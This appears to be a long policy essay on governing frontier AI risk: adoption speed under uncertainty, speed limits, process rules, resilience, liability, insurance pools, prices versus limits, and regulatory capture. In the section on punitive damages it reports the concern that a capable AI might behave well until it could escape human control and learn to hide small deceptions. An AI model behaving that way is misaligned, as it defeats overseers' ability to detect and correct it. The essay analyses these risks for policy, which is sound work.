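In their example, μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The industries where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt the new technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. If a disaster would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output, an industry has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years.

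If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Future output would also be so large that a short delay would sacrifice comparatively little of it.

Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Either way, the regulator must know roughly how much damage each industry could do. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of frontier AI, similarly criticises the model for needing an estimate of the damage in advance. The paper also raises the question of what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates a catastrophe.

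This model also assumes that people learn as much from the quiet years when hardly anyone uses the technology as when many people do. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of AI's harms. For example, researchers can't easily test in a laboratory whether chatbots will demotivate students over several years, or whether new ways of teaching will make up for it. In Gans's own model, people discover a harm only by using AI, and wider use makes the discovery more likely, so they would learn nothing about harms during a pause.

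### The difference in numbers

Suppose a country can adopt an AI system now or wait a year. The system brings $10 billion a year in benefits, but there is a 40% chance that it also does $30 billion of damage a year. On average the country would lose $2 billion a year, so if it has no prospect of learning more, it shouldn't adopt the system at all.

Now suppose either that a year of full use would show for certain whether the system is harmful, or that researchers could find out in a year without anyone using it. The table shows the expected gain over two years, in billions of dollars, ignoring interest.

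| How the country learns | Can it stop using the system? | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Only through use | No | −4 | 0 |
| Through research, without use | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| Through research, without use | No | −4 | 6 |

In the top row, the country loses $2 billion on average in the first year. It then has a 60% chance of learning that the system is safe and gaining $10 billion in the second, for an average total gain of $4 billion. If it waits, it learns nothing and still shouldn't adopt the system. This is Gans's case for moving faster. The bottom row is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay, since research gives the same answer without the risk of being stuck with the system.

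In Gans's model, a trial of the system in a tenth of the economy has only a 10% chance of revealing a harm. A year without visible harm would reduce the chance that the system is harmful from 40% to 37.5%, but full adoption makes sense only below 33%, so the country would have taken a risk without learning enough to justify full adoption. If the trial were certain to reveal the truth, it would be worth about $5 billion, even if that tenth of the economy could never switch back.

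Small trials are useful when small harms give warning of large ones. The break-ins of 2026 gave some warning of this kind. Developers learned about them by running the models, not by waiting, and the damage was modest. But the break-ins happened during tests that were supposed to be sealed off, so even laboratory testing exposed outsiders to some risk.

Gans's first row also depends on the country being able to withstand the first year's damage. Suppose a different system has a 1% chance of doing $3 trillion of damage a year. The country would lose about $10 billion on average by adopting it now, even if a year's use revealed the harm and the country could then stop. If the chance were 0.1%, the country would gain about $17 billion on average, so whether to adopt now depends on a probability that nobody knows.

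Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks. His argument for faster adoption is convincing for harms that a country can limit or repair. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, is more cautious about releases that nobody can undo. It recommends looking for reliable ways to learn in the laboratory. If there are none, the choice depends on how worried one is.

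How a developer releases a frontier model affects which case applies, since nobody can recall published weights. A government that accepted Gans's argument could still let customers use a new model through the developer's servers while delaying publication of its weights.

### What a speed limit could do

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that expands a technology it can't later scale back, and that learns both from expanding it and from the passage of time. The company may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can get the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

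The cap works because the regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows. If the company has good news or is reckless, the cap holds it back. If it goes slower than the cap allows, it probably has a reason to be careful, and society benefits from its caution. But the cap deals well only with information asymmetry, not with Knightian uncertainty, because the regulator in the model sets it using an initial probability that the technology is dangerous.

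A slower pace is also more useful if someone spends the extra time making AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at about 1% a month. In his scenario, without new safety research, the most advanced model would exceed that cap by a factor of about 57. Bringing the risk under the cap would take at least 17 months with all computing devoted to safety.

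Gan allows 30 months for the whole development, including a year's delay, because a rival might overtake the developer if development took longer. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet both the cap on risk and the deadline. His figures come from the forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. A regulator could promise to limit either the danger or the delay, but it would be guessing that it could do both.

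### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock want governments to delay restrictive rules and use the time to prepare for them. They call this "radical optionality" because it keeps options open and because they would spend almost without limit on the preparation. They think AI may change society as much as the industrial revolution did, so they would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money spent on a particular measure.

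In the coming year, the US government would require developers to report safety test results and security measures to a federal agency. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have amounted to about five companies each sending an email every few months. Audits would follow. Congress would protect any employee of an AI company who reports a serious danger, including those who don't work on safety. It would also establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law and increase its funding, since its British counterpart has had roughly ten times as much. The government could call up a reserve of private experts in an emergency.

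Winter and Bullock want an agency rather than Congress to define a frontier model, so that the definition can change quickly. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model, excluding other costs. Winter and Bullock would also let states keep their AI laws until Congress decides on a federal approach.

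The plan is weakest on when to stop preparing and start restricting. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger rules could be needed if serious dangers to public safety appear, but they don't say what evidence would be enough. A government could keep collecting reports while each new incident seemed slightly too small to justify a rule. The plan would be more convincing if it named some triggers in advance, an approach Winter and Bullock mention as one way to make rules flexible.

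They also take seriously the fear that officials with more capacity will regulate too soon or abuse their power, so their list leaves out wider emergency powers. That omission doesn't remove the danger, as the June export controls against Anthropic showed.

A catastrophe without warning would be strong evidence against radical optionality, since the government would have had nothing to respond to. So would a well-funded agency taking years to act on a clear warning. If AI progress stalled instead, most of the preparation would prove unnecessary, as Winter and Bullock admit, but the cost would be mainly public money.

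### Rules that produce evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that AI regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that evidence is essential, but argues that demanding too much of it before acting can keep a government from ever getting it. Companies have little reason to publish evidence that makes them look bad. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers couldn't learn from its mistakes.

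Lawyers may even advise companies not to write dangers down, because a victim could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues also warn against relying on a good safety record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes had made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings.

Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to label food with nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor evidence may be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require the label now, because the label produces information and costs little.

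They list 15 process measures, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, reports on how models behave after release, and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States only one, a government AI institute. If the US government followed their advice, it would enact the rest at the federal level over the coming year. Courts could compare developers' records, which would give careless developers a reason to improve before anyone was hurt.

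Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. In 2024, 17 researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Their article didn't disclose that five of them had ties to companies. It should have, but the omission doesn't make the argument wrong. The two sides are also closer than the comparison suggests. A duty to register a model is much less committal than a ban, and the 17 researchers supported a registry and incident reporting too, although they didn't say what role regulators should play.

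SB 53 is mostly this kind of process law, and it probably missed most of the 2026 break-ins. Requiring documents doesn't guarantee that they contain what matters. Casper and colleagues' argument would be weaker if the European Union's stronger duties revealed no more serious problems over several years than developers disclosed voluntarily elsewhere, or if a regulator received clear evidence of danger and did nothing with it. They accept that process rules may lead to stricter ones later, but argue that this would happen because the evidence had persuaded policymakers.

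### Preparing for harm nobody predicted

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more skeptical about prediction. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they call estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They don't want governments to restrict AI on the basis of such estimates. They favor resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from shocks, whichever forecast turns out to be right.

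A government that took this approach would spend the coming year repairing old software in hospitals and water companies, testing their backups, and making sure staff could run essential equipment by hand. It would also improve its ability to detect new diseases. Most of this would be useful even if AI never caused a catastrophe, because ordinary criminals attack hospitals and natural viruses spread too.

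Gans suggests similar investments, including a digital library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter. If someone later used AI to forge a document dated before 2024, the missing time stamp would reveal the forgery. The library would have to exist before the forgeries, so resilience still requires some guesses about what might go wrong. A government with a limited budget also has to decide whether to spend more on computer security or on disease detection.

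Better defences can make it less important to know the risk. In the earlier example, if defences cut the possible damage from $30 billion to $15 billion a year, the country would gain $4 billion a year on average from adopting the AI system at once. But this works only for harms that defences can reduce. Backups would help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, for example, but would do little against an AI system that nobody could shut down.

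The clearest evidence against resilience would be defenders falling further behind despite years of extra spending, for instance if attackers regularly exploited software flaws before anyone could fix them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal but might have done significant harm. Attackers would have had the model as soon as defenders did. Resilience may therefore require some control over when developers release models, so that defenders have time to fix the flaws these models can find.

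## Whether courts and insurers can price a catastrophe

Good defences can limit the damage an AI model does, but somebody still has to pay for the rest. Liability is supposed to make developers careful by making them pay for the harm their models cause. If the damages exceed what a developer can pay, much of that incentive disappears.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a frontier developer is worth $100 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm to society is $100 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion a year, because it can't lose more than it owns. For comparison, Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

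A safeguard that halved the chance of the catastrophe would be worth $50 billion a year to society but only $0.5 billion to the developer. One that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would save society $90 billion a year but be worth nothing to the developer, because either accident would bankrupt it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) discusses an effect that works the other way. If a company goes bankrupt, its victims get whatever money it has left, so money it spent earlier on safety reduces what they receive. Safety therefore costs the owners less when the company is likely to go bankrupt. With a 1% chance of bankruptcy, though, a dollar of safety still costs them about 99 cents, so the effect hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

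Trout reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for the damage. Small AI companies can have this problem even without a catastrophe. For example, *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell AI legal help and have possible liabilities far greater than their assets.

Trout also asked which AI developers could pay $20 billion, which he considers the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He concluded from their mid-2025 finances, which are now out of date, that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and OpenAI's case was unclear. But $10 trillion is 500 times as much as $20 billion, and more than any of these companies was worth.

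### Why insurers can't cover the rest

Compulsory insurance could help by making the developer pay each year for the risk of a distant catastrophe. In the example, however, full cover would cost at least $100 billion a year, as much as the company is worth. A more realistic policy might add $20 billion to what the developer can pay on its own. Victims could then collect $120 billion, or 1.2% of their losses.

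No group of insurers could sell full cover for the catastrophe. According to Trout, American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion more than they expect to owe. The catastrophe would cost about nine times that surplus, which also has to back home, car and business policies.

Insurers also need their clients' losses to be fairly independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients who use AI, and each has a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $200 million will cover the claims in about 998 years out of 1,000. But if all the clients use the same model and one fault harms them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

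The expected loss is $100 million whether or not losses are independent, but the insurer needs far more capital when they aren't. If investors want a 10% yearly return, that capital costs $1 billion a year instead of $20 million, and the premium would have to rise from about $120 million to $1.1 billion.

The second case is closer to how companies use frontier models. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that sells AI insurance. Still, one fault might not hurt every client, since companies use the same model for different tasks and with different safeguards.

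The lack of past losses makes a catastrophe harder to price. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and raising the limits as they learn from claims. They can learn about faulty chatbots that way, but a catastrophe might bankrupt them before they learned anything. Trout and colleagues add that AI agents are improving so quickly that even good records are soon out of date.

Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well with very little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one every 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate meant an incident every four years, and the government's meant one every 200. Trout notes that the insurers' estimate proved to be the right order of magnitude.

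Insurers do worse when they don't realise what they are covering. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed. The danger seems greater with AI, because many policies written for other purposes may already cover AI risks that nobody has priced.

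### What insurers cover in 2026

Many insurers are responding by excluding AI from their policies. In April 2026, The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank report that Fathom sponsored, describes the changes up to early August.

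More than 60 insurance groups had filed for AI exclusions by then. Most used standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which writes policy terms for much of the American market. W.R. Berkley went further and proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover over a false accusation that it had used AI. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

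Insurers that have permission to exclude AI from their policies may not use it. AIG got permission but said it had no current plans to do so. Insurers have also paid some AI claims under existing policies. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and they expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

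Several insurers already sell policies made for AI:

| Insurer | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Payment if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard |
| Armilla AI | Up to $25 million for failures such as false statements and poor performance |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Up to $50 million for companies that meet its safety standard |
| CFC | Explicit AI cover in seven kinds of policy since June 2026 |
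| Testudo Global | Cover since January 2026 for lawsuits over companies' use of generative AI |

These policies could help a company a lot if its chatbot gives customers bad advice, but they are tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which would pay at most 0.003% of a $10 trillion loss. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

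Exclusions protect insurers but don't reward careful clients. If an insurer refuses to cover AI on any terms, a company gets no discount for testing its agents. The company might use fewer agents, which would reduce the danger, but it might also give up safe uses.

Insurers could cause further damage by suddenly withdrawing cover. After the September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, insurers limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and major construction projects stalled because lenders required that cover. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers pulled out. This is a worst case, and Trout's employer would benefit from more demand for AI insurance.

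### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the danger they create before it turns into a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system assigned to recruit people for a drug trial manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would award them ordinary damages for their injuries, plus punitive damages because the case shows that the AI could have done something far worse.

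Whether this works depends on how often near misses occur. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with a harm 1,000 times as large as insurance could pay for, but only ten times as large if there are ten. The table applies his reasoning to the developer worth $100 billion. In every row, the average yearly bill would have to be $100 billion to match the expected harm to society.

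| Near misses per catastrophe | Near misses a year | Damages needed for each | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | $10 billion | Yes, up to ten times |
| 100 | 1 | $100 billion | Once, with everything it owns |
| 10 | 1 every ten years | $1 trillion | Only a tenth of it |

A developer in the top row would have to become much safer or shut down, which is the right outcome if the danger is that large. But it could try to prevent near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Weil says that a more capable AI might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Training a model to stop small deceptions could make this worse if the model learned to hide its behavior better. The developer would then pay less in punitive damages while the danger of a catastrophe stayed the same.

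Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July break-in. If the incident revealed a one in a million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, punitive damages should be $10 million. If the chance was one in a thousand, they should be $10 billion. A jury would have very little evidence for choosing between the two.

Trout (2024) makes this objection in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* and adds that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also doubts that developers could learn clearly from occasional verdicts what to fix, and thinks they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than good safeguards. Still, punitive damages seem useful where an accident clearly resembles a much larger one, for instance if a model helped someone release a dangerous germ that happened not to spread.

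### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout would have the government charge developers in advance. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join an AI Disaster Insurance Program and pay a fee for each training run. A public agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a survey how likely those disasters are.

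Developers would have a reason to understate the danger. Trout therefore suggests a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will say. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 40% of experts say a disaster has at least a 1% chance, and the experts had predicted that only 25% would say so, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, each expert does best by being honest, as long as most of the others are honest too.

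Trout would also consider ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. He wants heavy fines for collusion, and most of the experts would have no stake in the result.

The fee doesn't have to be very accurate to improve on liability. Suppose the experts put the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1%. The fee would be $10 billion a year instead of $100 billion. But if halving the danger also halved the fee, the developer would save $5 billion a year, ten times as much as it would save under liability alone.

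But an estimate that is too high could do serious harm. If the real chance of a catastrophe was 0.01%, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. If experts thought it was 1%, they would set a fee of $100 billion, which would probably shut down a developer whose models did far more good than harm. The survey can encourage experts to say what they believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong because nobody has measured the risk.

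The fee would also have to fall when a particular developer became safer. Trout mentions individual fees, but he recommends basing them on the computing power used in training, and his sample survey question is about the danger from a model of a given size. A developer might then reduce its fee by training a smaller model, but not by protecting the same model better.

He would spend the money on safety research and let developers help choose the projects. Under a method called quadratic financing, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a budget of $16 million. If one developer gave the full $4 million, the government would add nothing. The method directs more government money to research that several developers find useful but that each might otherwise leave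 the others to fund.

Trout acknowledges that the government couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction. For dangers that large, the program is in effect a tax. It would give developers a reason to be careful even if there were never a near miss, which Weil's plan can't do.

### What Price–Anderson can teach

Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Act specifies who is liable for an accident, requires plant operators to carry insurance and limits how much they can owe. If an accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers, the other operators contribute, with the government as a backstop beyond that.

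CSIS recommends preparing a similar arrangement for AI, one that Trout and colleagues had already sketched. Private insurance would pay about the first $500 million of losses, and an industry-funded pool would pay up to tens of billions more. This would help many victims of a $10 billion accident, but a $20 billion pool would cover only 0.2% of the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

The limit on liability could also make developers less careful. Suppose five developers shared the $20 billion pool equally and owed nothing beyond it. The developer in the example would risk $4 billion instead of $100 billion, so halving the danger would save it $20 million a year instead of $500 million, leaving aside its premiums. The other four would save $80 million between them, which gives them some reason to put pressure on it, but the combined saving of $100 million is only a fifth of what the developer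 alone would have saved without the limit. A cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but Weil rejects it because it weakens the incentive to prevent catastrophes.

A pool doesn't have to come with a cap, though. Trout would require the leading developers to carry a lot of insurance against particular catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The developers would then insure one another. He would not let them use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that would keep the money and the decisions in the same company.

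Trout points out that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, and he gives much of the credit to insurers, who inspect the plants and rate their safety. But a federal regulator also licenses the plants, so their record supports insurance combined with strict public rules.

AI would also be harder to insure than reactors. CSIS notes that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, and that a nuclear accident happens in one place. A fault in a frontier model could harm thousands of companies in different industries on the same day. Even for reactors, the government set fees crudely. It multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so running the plant more safely did not lower an operator's fee.

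### Whether insurers make their clients safer

The best evidence that compulsory insurance can solve the judgment-proof problem comes from gas stations. Their underground fuel tanks can leak and contaminate drinking water, and the owner of a small station may not be able to pay for the cleanup. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther (2011) argue that insurance can work where fines and safety rules don't, because bankruptcy lets small owners escape fines and regulators can't inspect every station. An insurer that charges more for riskier tanks gives the owner a reason to replace them before they leak.

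Trout cites this study as one of several suggesting that insurance reduces large pollution accidents. He found that insurance sometimes makes clients more careless about small, frequent pollution. He thinks insurers work harder when a single claim could cost them a lot, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get much more attention. OpenAI's reported cover is above that.

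But fuel tanks are much easier to insure than frontier models. There are hundreds of thousands of them, they resemble one another, and engineers know which designs leak less. The cleanup costs are also small enough for an insurer to pay.

Cyber insurance may be a closer comparison, and the evidence there is worse. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market, because officials hoped that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers found it difficult to judge a client's security, so most set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security would often have paid the same premium.

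Competition made the problem worse. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes insurers that kept using questionnaires because closer inspection might have annoyed clients. The insurers also often didn't know which protections worked. Claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers responded by doubling or tripling many premiums.

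Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their overall risk quite well. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks cost insurers about $3 billion, but cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. He blames the later losses on the pandemic, when people suddenly started working from home on poorly protected computers, but that can't explain why claims were already rising in 2019.

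Even if Trout is right about the overall price, that doesn't refute the main criticism. An insurer can profit by charging its clients enough to cover their average losses while giving none of them a reason to improve. Trout accepts that his figures are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price individual clients. He has better evidence in insurers' more recent use of continuous scans and required protections, but this doesn't show that their clients suffer fewer attacks.

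A single pool for AI might avoid some of these problems, because its insurers wouldn't have to compete by asking fewer questions. Trout made this argument in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), where he expected insurers to pool their money because no single one could cover a catastrophe. The insurers would still need to know which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits, tests and incident reports without waiting for insurers. Trout also wants more disclosure.

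### When a limit works better than a price

Liability, premiums and fees all put a price on danger and let the developer decide how careful to be. A safety standard sets a limit instead. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), assuming that the regulator doesn't know exactly what it will cost companies to comply. The expected advantage of a price over a limit is

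Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

C″ measures how quickly the cost of another unit of safety rises as a company buys more of it. B″ measures how the benefit of another unit changes, and is negative because each unit adds less than the one before. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of another unit. A price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when the cost of another unit changes more steeply than its benefit.

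Suppose the regulator thinks ten units of safety would be best and expects the tenth to cost $10 billion, the same as its benefit. It can require ten units or charge developers $10 billion for every unit they lack. Each unit costs $1 billion more than the one before, but there is an equal chance that all units will cost $2 billion more than expected or that all will cost $2 billion less. Under the charge, a developer would choose eight units if safety was expensive and 12 if it was cheap. Under the requirement, it would choose ten either way.

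If the benefit of another unit falls by $0.5 billion per unit, Δ is 4 × (−0.5 + 1) / 2, or 1. The charge is better by $1 billion on average, because it avoids overspending on safety when safety is expensive. If the benefit falls by $3 billion per unit, Δ is −4, so the limit is better by $4 billion. Stopping at eight units is then a serious mistake, because the two missing units would have prevented a great deal of harm.

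Slightly weaker precautions could probably make some catastrophes vastly worse. If each person with a virus infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies out, but if each infects 1.1, it grows. This favors a firm limit, rather than a price, on models that could help someone design a pathogen. A price can still work well for a very large harm if each extra precaution reduces the harm by about the same amount, so the size of the possible harm doesn't by itself determine which to use.

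Uncertainty about the harm doesn't settle whether a regulator should set a limit or a price, either. In Weitzman's formula for comparing them, σ² measures only uncertainty about costs. Uncertainty about the benefits of reducing harm affects the choice only if it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. A regulator who badly misjudges the danger will set the wrong limit or the wrong price.

Weitzman's model also assumes that the company can pay. Damages that a court orders after a $10 trillion catastrophe therefore aren't really the price in the model. A fee like Trout's, collected in advance, comes closer. The model also requires a regulator to know roughly how steep the costs and benefits are and to be able to measure safety, and neither condition holds for frontier AI today. Because the model covers a single decision, it leaves out what a government might learn by waiting and the fact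 that some harms can't be undone.

The basic formula also compares only a pure price with a pure limit, but a government could combine the two. It could forbid the release of models with certain dangerous abilities and charge a fee for the remaining risk from the models it allows.

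## Whether regulated companies come to steer their regulator

A ban on releasing certain models could cost a frontier developer billions of dollars, so developers will try to influence whoever decides whether to impose one. Some of their advice will be useful, because they know their models better than anyone else. The danger is regulatory capture, in which the regulator ends up serving the companies' interests over the public's.

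### Why a few companies can beat millions of voters

The modern theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. For example, US limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but newcomers would have claimed a share of it. Stigler concluded that an industry with enough political power will usually ask the government to keep competitors out rather than give it cash.

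Stigler argued that voters put up with this, even though they outnumber refiners, because small groups organise more easily than large ones, an idea he took from Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose five AI developers persuade Congress to drop a safety requirement. The change saves each of them $200 million a year but adds $2 billion a year in expected harm, so the country as a whole loses $1 billion a year. Spread over 340 million Americans, the harm comes to about $6 each. Each developer can afford a team of lobbyists, while a citizen who spent an afternoon fighting the change would give up more than $6 worth of time.

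The same reasoning applies to a rule that raises prices by shutting out competitors, so capture can make rules either too weak or too strict.

Stigler admitted that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurts the industry, but he considered these cases exceptional. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version of the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman pointed out that large drug companies can afford the required safety trials far more easily than small ones, and that many small banks disappeared after the 2010 reforms meant to make banks safer. A rule can therefore protect big companies from competition and still be worth having.

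### What 17 interviews found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Kevin Wei held the interviews in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at American and European think tanks, but nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

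| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that rules would help China win an AI arms race |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with lawmakers |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for research labs, or lending them computers they can't afford |
| Managing information | 9 | Keeping quiet about what data a model learned from |
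| Status | 7 | Politicians' wish to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Officials depend on companies for expertise, and companies can exploit this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and ask the dominant technology companies for help, even though those companies have a stake in the answer. A former congressional staffer told Wei that companies like to argue about technical details because they have more of the statistics and can produce new ones. The staffer compared it to debating the military about whether a strategy will work. These arguments help companies even when nobody lies, because discussing how to design a test leaves less time to ask whether the model should be released.

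Employees also move between government and industry. Cédric O was a senior French official and a known critic of the technology industry. He then co-founded the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Some of the experts expected more such moves once governments had AI rules to enforce, because companies subject to the rules would value the people who wrote them.

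Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. One thought developers hadn't yet turned their models into successful products, and so weren't yet trying to keep competitors out. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

Both arguments look weaker now. The largest developers earn billions of dollars a year and face competition. R Street Institute cites research in which the technical lead passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and says that prices for AI of a given quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. An established developer could gain a lot from a rule that slowed its competitors.

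The interviews are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the experts at random, and showing them a list may have prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Only one expert mentioned companies overwhelming officials with more information than they can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. It found that businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses also weren't unusually likely to cite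 their own work.

Tran and colleagues therefore doubt that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But companies also use lobbyists and private meetings, which the study didn't cover. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of Washington's AI lobbyists in 2023.

### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people are often too quick to blame capture when regulation goes wrong. They compare diagnosing capture to investigating a murder. If neighbours heard a son arguing with his father days before the father's murder, the police should talk to the son, but a court shouldn't convict him on the argument alone.

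Their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, requires evidence on three points:

- what the public interest is
- whether the rules or their enforcement have repeatedly moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- whether the industry intended this and acted to bring it about

People can easily skip some of this evidence, as the use of one famous letter shows. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission. He thought the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted him ever since as proof that the railroads captured it. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter contains only a prediction. Showing capture would require looking at what the commission did.

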